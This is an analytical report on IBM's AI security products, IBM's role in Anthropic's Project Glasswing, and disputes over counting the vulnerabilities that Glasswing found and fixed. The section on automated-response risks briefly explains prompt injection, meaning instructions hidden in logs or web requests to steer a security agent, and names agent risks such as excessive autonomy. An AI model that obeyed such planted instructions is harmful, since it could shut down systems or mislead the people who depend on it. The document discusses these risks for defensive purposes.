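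Suppose the Linux vendor has released a patch for the payment system. Concert would put it at the top of the plan and request a change for the next maintenance window, perhaps 2 a.m. on Sunday. Once an engineer approved the request, a script would install the patch on each payment server. If there were no patch, the bank could turn off the vulnerable feature or set a firewall rule to block the requests that trigger the leak. The April assessment is supposed to recommend safeguards like these, and Autonomous Security is meant to enforce policies through the bank's existing firewall. These safeguards would leave the flaw in place, and a firewall rule that was too broad would reject genuine payments.

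Good independent evidence supports this kind of ranking. VulnCheck keeps a list of *known exploited vulnerabilities*, flaws for which there is evidence of real attacks. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* reports that the company added only about 14 flaws to this list for every 1,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, so a team that treated every high score as urgent would waste much of its effort. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also tells federal agencies to prioritise by risk, and recommends patching in as little as three days when there are warning signs such as public exposure or active attacks. Exposure deserves a lot of weight, since Rapid7 found that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no action by a user, up from 53% a year earlier.

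### How fast are attackers?

IBM's main argument for automation is that attackers have become too fast for people. Mark Hughes, who leads IBM Consulting's cybersecurity services, told IBM's news site in May that exploiting a published vulnerability had taken 23 days on average a year earlier. He said the time had fallen to nine hours "using some of these frontier models".

Neither Hughes nor the article gives a source for these numbers, a sample size or a definition of exploitation. The two figures may also measure different things. The 23 days sound like the time real attackers took, while the nine hours could be the time a model needs to write a working exploit. That would be believable, given the exploit that Mythos Preview wrote overnight for Anthropic's engineers. But even if a model can write an exploit in nine hours, criminals may not be using it that soon after publication.

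The time before exploitation cited in IBM's marketing has continued to shrink. In October, the Japanese trade site Cloud Watch (2026) ran a sponsored article about a talk by an IBM Japan engineer, with a headline that put the time left at close to one minute.

IBM also cites a 44% annual rise in the exploitation of public-facing applications (software that outsiders can reach). The figure comes from the 2026 Threat Intelligence Index by X-Force, IBM's threat research and incident-response team. IBM's article doesn't give the number of attacks or explain how X-Force counted them. A company's caseload can also change because its clients change. More importantly, the figure measures how often attackers exploited these applications, not how quickly. TechInformed quoted the index in its coverage of the April launch, so the rise must have happened almost entirely before anyone outside Anthropic's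 circle had Mythos Preview. AI may have contributed, as IBM says, but the percentage alone cannot show that.

VulnCheck's data, reported in Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026*, show a much less dramatic picture. Among flaws that VulnCheck first recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026, the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The share exploited on or before publication day fell from about 29% to 23%, roughly its 2024 level.

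The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) helps explain the lower median. Of the 495 flaws, attackers had exploited 116 by publication day and another 75 within the following month, a combined 39%, compared with 38% in 2025. The share of newly exploited flaws that were more than a year old changed more, falling from 36% to 30%. The very fast attacks that IBM emphasises therefore made up about the same share of the total as the year before.

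VulnCheck sells data on exploitation, and it can only count attacks that somebody notices and reports. Its data also stop in June 2026, before many attackers could have had a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Mandiant's average of minus seven days for 2025 is not directly comparable with Hughes's claim, because it includes attacks that began before a patch existed, while Hughes was talking about published flaws. None of these measurements supports a general fall from 23 days to nine hours.

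IBM has a good case for faster patching without that claim. In VulnCheck's data, nearly two in five exploited flaws came under attack within about a month of publication, sooner than Verizon's median of 43 days for patching. Patching in days instead of weeks would therefore prevent many attacks. It would help much less with the 23% of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by publication day. Companies depend on temporary safeguards and on detecting intruders for those. Hughes similarly told IBM's news site that companies could not simply wait for a patch and had to make their existing controls work faster.

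### Results from customers and from IBM

The best-known customer result comes from Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company. IBM reported in July 2025 that a pilot of Concert there had cut the median time to patch a critical vulnerability from 80 hours to eight. IBM did not say how many machines the pilot covered, how long it ran or at what point it began timing each patch. The starting point could matter a great deal, because the original 80 hours, a little over three days, was already far below Verizon's median. Either Deutsche Telekom was unusually quick or the pilot timed only part of the process. Deutsche Telekom's chief information officer, Peter Leukert, praised the product in IBM's announcement but did not repeat the figures.

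Several of IBM's later claims seem to come from this one pilot. IBM's *Application vulnerability management* advertises up to 90% less time to resolve critical CVEs and a "90% reduction in risk exposure", citing the same footnote for both. A fall from 80 hours to eight is exactly 90%. If that is where both numbers come from, IBM has treated a 90% cut in resolution time as a 90% cut in risk, which cannot be right because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. IBM also says Deutsche Telekom cut its patching costs by 78%.

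IBM's own developers reported a smaller gain in 2024. IBM's *Better CVE management and faster development with AI* says the team building Concert used it to review about 200 open CVEs in six person-weeks, when they would normally have expected to need eight or more. The eight weeks is an estimate, but reducing the time by about a quarter seems plausible for triage, where people still have to agree on what matters.

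Both results predate the 2026 platform. IBM published no customer results when it launched the assessment, Autonomous Security or Secure Coder. No independent test of any of the four products appears to be public.

### The risks of automated response

The main risk in Concert's automatic patching is bad timing. Microsoft, Red Hat and other vendors write the operating-system patches, so the AI only has to choose which machines to patch and when. If its map omitted a link between the payment system and a database, Concert could restart the database while customers were paying. IBM's safeguards for this are reasonable. An expert approves the change, the installation waits for a maintenance window, and Concert keeps a record.

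These safeguards also take time. If the patch for the payment system came out on a Monday and the next window was on Sunday, the bank would be exposed for six days, however quickly Concert wrote the plan. The bank could let the most urgent changes skip the queue, but then it would have less protection against an outage.

Secure Coder's AI can propose a fix, but the fix may break something else, as a few of Mythos Preview's fixes did at Cloudflare. A developer who understands the code may notice the problem, but one who accepts dozens of suggestions a day could miss it. Companies therefore still need to run their usual tests on new code.

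Autonomous Security carries the most risk because its agents can act across all of a company's security tools. To be useful, they need permission to change firewall rules, disable accounts or isolate machines. An agent that mistakes a busy shopping day for an attack could shut down the company's payment system. Attackers could also try to cause such a mistake through *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in material that an AI model will read, such as a web request that ends up in a log. TechInformed's report on the launch cites a list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit software-security group, that includes prompt injection, excessive autonomy and cascading failures.

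IBM says the service enforces the customer's policies and reports to its governance systems. Reporting helps people understand mistakes but does not prevent them. IBM did not say at launch whether customers can limit what each agent may do, or how they can undo an action. A cautious customer could let the agents investigate freely but require approval before they disconnect anything important.

IBM's tools can have vulnerabilities too. An IBM security bulletin lists a flaw in an open-source component that Concert uses to unpack RAR archives. The component did not limit how much memory an archive could take up, so a malicious file could crash the program. This is similar to the Satchel example, with IBM as the company that had to update its copy.

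Other flaws in Concert were much more serious. vuln.today's *Concert* lists 76 CVEs for the product. One, published in September 2026 with a CVSS score of 9.8, let anyone who could reach Concert over the network run commands on it without logging in. Another gave users with few privileges access to resources they should not have been able to see or change, because IBM had defined permissions with wildcards that match everything instead of naming each resource. IBM released patches for both, and vuln.today reported no attacks that used them. In November, OffSeq's *IBM Concert 1.0 through 3.0.1.1 contains components that allow* (2026) listed another flaw with a score of 9.8, for potentially unsafe command execution.

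A long list of CVEs can mean that a company is searching its own product carefully. But Concert records where a customer's unpatched flaws are, and it may have permission to install software on the affected machines. An attacker who took it over could learn where the customer was weakest and perhaps use Concert's access to get in. By the logic of IBM's own ranking, Concert should be near the top of a customer's list of systems to patch.

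## 19 May 2026: IBM says it has joined

IBM announced in a press release about its security products that it had joined Project Glasswing. It said it was already finding and fixing flaws through the programme, but it did not name any flaws, repaired products or open-source projects, and it gave no totals. As of early December 2026, IBM does not appear to have publicly tied any specific fix to Glasswing.

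### How IBM came to join

IBM (2025) had already announced a partnership with Anthropic in October 2025 to build Claude models into IBM's software and developer tools. One of these tools was the coding assistant Bob, then in private preview, which IBM said used several companies' models, including Claude. The partnership was mainly about writing software faster, and it did not make IBM a Glasswing launch partner six months later.

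The day after the launch, Charles Wilt wrote to a mailing list for users of IBM's midrange computers that IBM's absence was "a bit concerning" (quoted in Sam, 2026). He supposed that IBM i, an operating system for business computers, was in little danger because its source code is closed. But he had expected IBM to take part because it works on many open-source projects, and he wondered whether Anthropic had just left it off the list.

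That guess may have been right. In April, Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations it did not name, and IBM could have been one of them. IBM has not said when it joined, but it described the Glasswing work as "ongoing" in its 19 May headline, which suggests that the work had started some time before.

IBM may have kept quiet because of confidentiality terms. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reported for Reuters on 18 May that Anthropic had begun telling partners the previous week that they could generally disclose their involvement. They could also share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, maintainers, the media or the public if they followed responsible-disclosure norms. IBM announced its membership on 19 May.

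Anthropic and its critics disagreed about who had wanted the secrecy. In a letter reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer blamed a non-disclosure agreement that Anthropic required participants to sign. Anthropic told Reuters that there was never a Glasswing-specific non-disclosure agreement. It said partners had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared becoming targets for attackers. Either way, IBM's silence before mid-May is not evidence that it was outside the programme. Since then, IBM has been much freer to describe its work, although it still has to keep unfixed flaws private.

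### Red Hat's statements

Red Hat was more guarded. In its customer FAQ in early May, it declined to say whether it was participating in Glasswing or using Mythos, stating that it did not comment on specific outside research programmes or tools. Asked about flaws found through Glasswing, it said it had not yet identified any confirmed significant vulnerabilities in its environments.

On 28 May, IBM and Red Hat said that Lightwell, their new service for fixing open-source software, "incorporates learnings" from Glasswing. By November, Red Hat's Lightwell product page listed Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak and the Linux Foundation's Akrites project as industry efforts "we're also joining".

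Red Hat had gone from refusing to discuss Glasswing to naming it on a sales page. But neither later statement makes clear whether Red Hat's engineers have used Mythos Preview. IBM did not say in May whether its membership covered Red Hat, which matters because Red Hat has much of the IBM group's open-source expertise and many of its relationships with maintainers.

### The claims in the release

IBM's claim that it has joined is the easiest to believe, because it named Anthropic as its partner in a public statement that Anthropic could have denied at once. IBM did not say how many of its staff could use the model or how much code they had scanned with it.

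IBM gave no example to support its claim that it had been "identifying and remediating vulnerabilities in widely used software". That could mean anything from one minor bug in one library to hundreds of serious flaws. It could also include flaws in IBM's own products, many of which are widely used.

Rob Thomas, the head of IBM's software business, said the company had been hardening its own products but did not say which ones. IBM customers could not tell from this whether the software they ran had become safer, or whether they needed to install an update to benefit.

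IBM said it shared its results through coordinated disclosure, upstream patches and advice to other participants. Outsiders would not normally see the advice, or reports still under embargo, but patches to open-source projects are usually public once the maintainers accept them. IBM could have linked to one without revealing anything new, but it did not.

Embargoes justify some of the missing detail. Under the 90-day convention that Anthropic was using, IBM could have kept any unpatched open-source flaw it found on 19 May private until 17 August. But IBM could still have published a total or described flaws that maintainers had already fixed, and Mozilla did both for Firefox.

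### How IBM uses Mythos Preview

Jamie Thomas, IBM's enterprise security executive, gave a fuller account in an IBM blog post, *Putting frontier AI to work to strengthen defenses*. IBM takes what Thomas calls a "multi-model approach", choosing among AI models and conventional tools based on their effectiveness, governance and risk controls. Red Hat had listed the same three criteria in its FAQ when it declined to name any tools.

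Among the conventional tools, *software composition analysis* identifies the components in a product and checks them against known vulnerabilities. *Static analysis* examines code without running it, while *dynamic analysis* tests a running program. IBM also scans for exposed secrets and for problems in software images, the packaged copies it runs programs from. Composition analysis cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported, so a model like Mythos Preview is probably most useful for finding unknown flaws in the code itself.

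Thomas wrote that IBM had applied AI models, including Mythos Preview, in three areas:

- **Detection and analysis.** AI helps staff identify the most serious threats and decide which to handle first. IBM's goal is to reduce the time between detecting a problem and fixing it.
- **Software development.** IBM is working to use AI throughout the life of a product to assess vulnerabilities, analyse code, rank repairs and coordinate the response.
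- **Repair.** IBM uses AI and conventional tools to triage and fix vulnerabilities automatically, but Thomas says engineers still oversee the process and IBM's incident-response team still coordinates it.

Thomas did not say which of these tasks Mythos Preview performs. IBM might use it to search source code for new flaws and use cheaper models to sort alerts, or it might use Mythos Preview for both. The post also mixes finished work with plans. It describes IBM as "introducing" AI for detection and "working to embed" it in software development, so at least some of the programme was unfinished in May.

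The most specific plan is to use Bob to automate testing. Suppose the volunteers who maintain the fictional Satchel library have fixed its memory flaw. Before shipping the fix in its document product, IBM has to check that ordinary files still open and that malicious ones no longer cause an overrun. It may have to repeat this for every version that customers use. Bob could write these tests and the code that runs them, leaving engineers more time to review the results.

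This is a sensible use of AI because testing can delay a fix long after someone has found the flaw. But if one model writes both the patch and its tests, it may overlook the same case in both. Thomas does not report how much time Bob has saved or how often its tests have missed a problem.

Thomas also calls Mythos Preview a "security-focused version of Claude", and IBM's news article about the announcement puts it in a new category of systems designed for cybersecurity analysis. Both descriptions are misleading, because Anthropic attributes the model's security skills to its general ability with software. Thomas may have meant that Glasswing members use it for security, which is true.

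Because these skills come with general coding ability, any sufficiently good coding model may also be good at finding and exploiting flaws, whoever develops it. IBM's customers may therefore need to prepare for such models from many developers, rather than watch for a few specialised ones.

### New work and existing products

IBM called the announcement an expansion of its security programme, but the products it promoted were already available in some form.

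| Part of the release | Status on 19 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Membership of Glasswing | Announced publicly for the first time |
| Concert | On sale since 2024, with a larger platform in preview since 5 May |
| Concert Secure Coder | In preview since 5 May |
| Autonomous Security | Launched on 15 April |
| Supported versions of open-source software | An established IBM and Red Hat business |

IBM also said on its own news site that it had expanded its security work "this week" with new tools for automated detection and response. The tool described in the article, Autonomous Security, was almost five weeks old.

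The press release's headline described IBM's security products as "strengthened" by the Glasswing work, but IBM did not explain how. Rob Thomas talked first about Concert and the help IBM gives clients, then introduced the Glasswing work with the word "separately". So there is no clear reason to think a customer who bought Concert in May was getting anything IBM had learned from Mythos Preview.

Jamie Thomas publicly advised companies to keep software up to date, automate patching, report vulnerabilities and use *zero trust*, which means continually checking users and devices instead of trusting anything already inside the network. This advice is reasonable but not new either, since most of it would have been good before frontier models existed. Anthropic and Cloudflare gave defenders more practical help by explaining how they set up their searches and what went wrong.

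### What has appeared since May

No IBM security bulletin, CVE record or upstream patch that credits IBM's Glasswing work appears to be public. This is not strong evidence against IBM, because a bulletin or patch need not name the tool that found the flaw. In April, VulnCheck found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's own researchers, but only one explicitly attributed to Glasswing.

Other records are also unlikely to show IBM's contribution. IBM's public page thanking people who report flaws in its products would not normally list IBM employees who found flaws with Mythos Preview, because it is for people who report flaws to IBM. The seven names listed for 2026 by June did not include Anthropic. Anthropic's public ledger covers flaws that Anthropic disclosed, so it would not normally include a flaw that IBM found and reported on its own. The ledger's 202 fixed findings, as counted by Garrity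 (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, therefore cannot measure IBM's contribution, and neither can the count of 217 that Poireault (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

On 15 August, IBM published an advisory with fixes for 191 security flaws (CVEs) in AIX, its version of Unix, and VIOS, which lets several virtual machines share a server's storage and network connections. According to Security NEXT's *IBMの「AIX」「PowerVM VIOS」に多数脆弱性*, a Japanese news report, 35 of the flaws had severity scores of at least 9.0. Three scored 9.9 because they let someone with few privileges run commands on the machine remotely.

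IBM i, the system that Wilt had thought fairly safe, also received many fixes. Bidwell (2026), in *IBM i PTF Guide, Volume 28, Number 28*, counted 40 security vulnerabilities and called the number "truly amazing". Bidwell seems to have counted bulletins, since many of those listed cover several flaws. IBM's bulletin on NetServer, which shares files over a network, lists 15 CVEs. IBM reports that one flaw in IBM i, scored 9.6, let a logged-in attacker gain extra privileges remotely, and that a flaw in the related product Db2 Mirror, scored 9.8, let an attacker bypass the login.

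The August notices include all thirteen CVE numbers from CVE-2026-16857 to CVE-2026-16869, six for AIX and VIOS and seven for IBM i. Since the two operating systems have separate bulletins, this unbroken run suggests that IBM registered flaws from both at about the same time, perhaps after a coordinated search of its own code.

IBM had said in May that it was hardening its products, so one would expect a coordinated search for flaws. But the numbers cannot show which tool found the flaws, or even that AI found them. IBM uses several models and many conventional scanners, and outside researchers may have reported some of the problems. The AIX advisory also includes flaws in other companies' software, and IBM delivered the fixes in service packs, which collect many changes into one release. Disclosures were rising elsewhere too, and Epoch AI tracked the increase across 21 large organisations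 and projects, including IBM, Red Hat, Microsoft and Google.

IBM continued to release fixes, but on a smaller scale. On 30 November, it disclosed 20 more flaws in AIX and VIOS, two of them with severity scores of 9.8, according to Security NEXT's *IBM「AIX」「PowerVM VIOS」に脆弱性* (2026). One of the two was a memory overrun in the software that reads files over a network. The other let attackers run commands through a tool that administrators use to install systems remotely.

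IBM gave its first total for open-source software in October, when it announced that it and Red Hat had fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used Java libraries (IBM, 2026). IBM credited Lightwell and "AI-assisted engineering workflows" but did not mention Glasswing or name a model. Mythos Preview might have contributed, since IBM had said in May that Lightwell drew on lessons from Glasswing, but the October announcement is not evidence that it did.

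Outsiders cannot check the total either. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Java library vulnerabilities* that the companies gave no library names, CVE numbers, severity ratings or time frame. IBM also called the same 400 problems "bugs" elsewhere in its announcement. If some were ordinary bugs that no attacker could exploit, the number of vulnerabilities would be lower than 400.

### A security effort or a sales launch?

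The press release mainly promoted IBM's products. IBM put its product portfolio first in the headline and promoted tools it had already announced, but described the Glasswing work only in general terms. IBM also had a commercial reason to advertise its connection with Anthropic, since it was building Claude into products for its customers.

Still, the security work was probably real. IBM's business depends on customers trusting its software with bank payments and other critical work, so it had a strong reason to search its own code before attackers did. It would also have been odd for IBM to obtain a model as capable as Mythos Preview and not use it. The August fixes show that IBM was repairing many serious flaws, and they are probably the best public sign of the hardening that Rob Thomas described.

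The evidence is weaker for IBM's open-source contribution under Glasswing. Seven months after the programme began, IBM should be able to name at least a few upstream patches whose embargoes have ended. It could also say how many findings Mythos Preview produced, how many its engineers confirmed and how many are now fixed. Those totals would let customers judge how much of IBM's security work came from Glasswing, without helping attackers.

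## May to November 2026: Glasswing grows and its results are counted

Without totals from IBM, outsiders have to judge Glasswing mostly by Anthropic's counts of the flaws its own models found in open-source software. Anthropic first published those counts in May. By November, VulnCheck was using them to argue that Glasswing had failed, but Anthropic's dashboard showed nearly three times as many fixes on the same date.

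### Wider access

On 2 June, two weeks after IBM announced its membership, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came from more than 15 countries and covered industries that the first group had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. The expansion partly answered Schneier and Lie's objection about hospitals and power grids, but Anthropic still chose the members.

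On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that one was Fable 5, which Anthropic had to disable worldwide. It is unclear whether Glasswing members lost access to a model they were using. If the order covered only models newer than Mythos Preview, their scans could have continued.

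In August, Anthropic opened Mythos 5's security capabilities to more defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals access to its models with fewer of the safeguards that normally block security work. The programme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing members are moving to the Specialized Access tier.

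In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd describes this as a merger of the two programmes. The change made Glasswing less exclusive than when IBM announced its membership in May, because IBM's competitors and customers could now apply for access to a newer model than the one Glasswing started with.

### What Anthropic counted in May

Anthropic's update of 22 May contained two sets of results. The larger set covered the members' own software. Most members had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, and the total was more than ten thousand. Cloudflare, for example, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not publish a list of the flaws that made up the total. It also attributed the total to itself and its partners in one place and to the partners alone in another, so it is unclear whether the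 number includes Anthropic's own open-source findings.

Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The model produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the findings rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

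From this, Anthropic estimated that the model was "on track to have surfaced" nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code, even if it found nothing more (62.4% of 6,202 is about 3,870). Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of these. The other 2,800 or so were projected from 4,450 findings that nobody had checked yet. Six days later, in its press release of 28 May, IBM presented the nearly 3,900 as flaws that had already been identified, which made the confirmed total look about three and a half times as large as it was.

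The projection is reasonable if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. Anthropic did not say how it chose which findings to review first, and if reviewers started with the most convincing reports, they would confirm a smaller share of the rest. On the other hand, the projection leaves out about 16,800 findings that the model rated medium or low. Reviewers had confirmed only about 140 of those by then, and some of the others may be more serious than the model rated them.

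Far fewer findings had led to a fix. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Reviewers had confirmed another 827 that Anthropic had not yet reported. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97, according to dashboard text quoted in an Openwall mailing-list post (2026).

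Subtracting the serious flaws from these totals leaves about 1,070 less serious reports with 22 patches, or 2%. This suggests that maintainers were dealing with the worst problems first, which is sensible when time is limited, although the severity ratings are partly the model's own. The overall fix rate can therefore be low even when the rate for serious flaws is higher.

One of the 75 was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that browsers and other programs use to check a website's identity. The attacker could then run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the bank's customers.

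Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90-day disclosure period. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic had to search for those fixes with Claude. It also conceded that its reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers.

### What counts as a fix?

Anthropic last updated its dashboard on 2 November, and no newer totals appear to be public as of early December. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines what each total counts. If one of Anthropic's models had found the flaw in the fictional Satchel library, the finding would become a "candidate" as soon as the model recorded the crash, before anyone had checked it. It would also count as valid if an outside firm reproduced the crash and judged it a real vulnerability. It would count as reported once Satchel's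 two volunteers had been sent the details, and as "patched upstream" once they had released a fix, even if they never replied.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed valid by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

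The share of reported findings with a patch doubled while the number of reports more than tripled. The November totals cover findings from Anthropic's open-source scanning since 1 November 2025, five months before Glasswing began, and some came from Claude models other than Mythos Preview. Critics and reporters still usually call these totals Glasswing's results.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by its researcher Patrick Garrity, reads the same data as a "staggering failure". Garrity counted 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. He took the 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Both the number of fixes and the number to divide it by are open to argument, and the choices change the result by a factor of more than twenty:

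| Fixes counted | Share of all 37,966 findings | Share of the 5,087 reported |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 0.57% | 4.3% |
| 629 "patched upstream" on the dashboard | 1.7% | 12.4% |

VulnCheck's figures give the lowest of the four rates. The larger denominator includes almost 33,000 findings that Anthropic does not count as reported, and maintainers can hardly be blamed for not acting on those. The 12.4% rate is therefore better for judging how maintainers respond to the reports they receive. The rate for all findings is more useful for judging how far Glasswing had improved security. Anthropic had promoted the project with the thousands of flaws its model had found, but fewer than 2% had led to a known fix.

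The two sides' counts of those reports differ by only four. Poireault gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger, in which 4,866 findings were with maintainers and 217 were fixed, for a total of 5,083. The dashboard shows 5,087.

The disagreement over fixes is harder to explain. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article that compares VulnCheck's claims with Anthropic's data, treats the 217 as the part of the 629 that the ledger also marks as fixed. Anthropic keeps the project's name and the type of flaw out of the ledger until the disclosure period ends, so it may also wait to mark some patched findings as fixed. That delay cannot explain the whole gap. Garrity noted in early September that the dashboard already showed 421 patched findings. Under Anthropic's usual wait of 45 days after a patch, the details of all 421 should have been public by late October, yet the ledger marked only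 217 as fixed on 2 November.

Anthropic's glossary does not explain the remaining difference. Garrity suspects that Anthropic maintains the ledger partly with AI and checks it too little. VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September is based on the ledger, while the dashboard showed an increase of 208.

Even so, maintainers had not patched seven out of eight reported findings, though they had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports (71%). Many of the reports were recent. The ledger listed about 2,300 reported findings in early September and more than twice as many in November, although Anthropic updates it in occasional large batches, so the timing is uncertain. Some reports will also turn out to be wrong or too minor to fix.

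For comparison, Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws in open-source software and has reported 120 findings to 15 projects. Someone checks every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen has a reason to make his own work look good, and the 15 projects may not be typical. But the fix rate is consistent with the complaint that too many of Anthropic's reports leave the checking to the recipient.

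VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells vulnerability data and gets attention by finding fault with a famous programme. Its September analysis ended by inviting readers to try its products. Cornelißen confirmed that VulnCheck's counts are accurate, so the bias is more likely to show in which numbers it compares. Poireault asked Anthropic for comment on the November analysis but had not received a reply when the article was published.

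One of VulnCheck's own counts is more favourable to Anthropic than the ledger. Garrity searched CVE records, advisories and changes to the Linux kernel and found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic. The dashboard listed only 230, alongside 503 GitHub Security Advisories (a similar kind of public notice). The figure of 442 somewhat overstates the number of separate flaws because a few have two CVE numbers. It is about 0.5% of the more than 90,000 CVEs published in 2026, but any single finder would be unlikely to account for a large share of that total.

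Attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws, including a critical one in the publishing software Ghost that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Garrity argues that this low number undermines Anthropic's warnings about danger. That does not follow, because the purpose of finding flaws early is to fix them before attackers use them. Two exploited flaws would be a good result if the other 440 were dangerous, but not if attackers would never have used them anyway, and the count doesn't show which is true.

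### The 94.2% true-positive rate

Anthropic's dashboard shows a true-positive rate of 94.2%, up from 90.8% in May. The rate is based on outside firms' reviews, which confirmed 6,009 of 6,376 findings. The firms had reviewed only 17% of all candidates and, at least in May, had concentrated on those the model rated high or critical. The rate is therefore weak evidence about the other 31,590 candidates. It also excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic reported directly, which the company warns may contain false positives.

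"Valid" here also includes flaws that somebody else had already reported, and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because attackers cannot normally reach the code. Anthropic says that it has to define the rate this way because the firms judge each flaw before a maintainer has seen the report. It calls the number of true positives only one proxy for impact, and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to appear.

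VulnCheck asks how the rate could rise while duplicates and withdrawn findings accumulated. Duplicates don't lower the rate because the definition counts them as valid. But there is a real weakness in how the rate treats rejected findings. If a maintainer rejects a finding that a firm has confirmed, the rate does not seem to fall. An IBM customer should take "94.2%" to mean that specialists could usually reproduce the problem, not that 94% of the reports led to a useful fix.

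Anthropic reported 1,862 findings after a firm had reviewed them, less than a third of the 6,009 confirmed. It says it has left many confirmed bugs unreported because of limited capacity. Others were presumably duplicates or had already gone directly to the maintainers, but Anthropic does not say how many.

### Duplicates

The number of ledger entries marked "duplicate" rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November. Anthropic uses that label when a finding turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck took the increase as proof of its warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic marks flaws already known from elsewhere as "withdrawn". That label also covers retracted findings and some edited ones, and 419 entries had it in November.

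Most of the duplicates came from Anthropic's own poor sorting, and maintainers had to deal with them. Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. In November, the dashboard showed 3,225. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many findings that duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. By then, maintainers had received them. Agents searching different parts of a program can easily find the same bug twice, since one bad size check can cause crashes in several places. A maintainer may have to investigate each crash to learn that they share a cause.

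Rediscovery by outsiders does happen too. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### OSS Scanner

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings straight from the model to open-source projects that sign up, without a human reviewing them first. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by then its models had produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and that people had been able to review only about 6,000. This gap is likely to grow, because models are getting better at finding vulnerabilities and human reviewers have not sped up comparably. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, the share that language models found rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to more than 85% in 2026.

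The service is free. A project's core maintainers apply through GitHub, and Anthropic accepts established projects that matter to the security of many users. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, describes what happens next:

1. The maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity. This is much like the threat model that improved results for other teams.
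2. Anthropic scans the project and emails a bundle of reports, with instructions for reproducing each flaw and sometimes a proposed patch.
3. The maintainers decide which reports are right and what to fix first.
4. Later scans look for newly introduced flaws and ones that earlier scans missed. Maintainers can pause the reports or leave the service.

Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline. If Anthropic later confirms a finding through its normal process, the 90 days may begin when it tells the maintainers it has done so. This is a sensible concession, because otherwise a project that volunteered for a scan could face dozens of deadlines for problems nobody had checked.

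Penetration testers, who test security by attacking systems, checked 97 findings from an early version of the scanner. The findings came from 48 projects, and the model had rated all of them high or critical severity. The testers found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. That is an excellent result for unreviewed reports, but it does not show how good the scanner's medium- and low-severity findings are.

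Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them at once. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* calls the results of Mythos-based scans of two foundation projects specific and well reasoned. It also describes a growing volume of AI-generated reports from people who simply forward whatever a model produces. Anthropic had donated money to the foundation, which may have made its assessment more positive.

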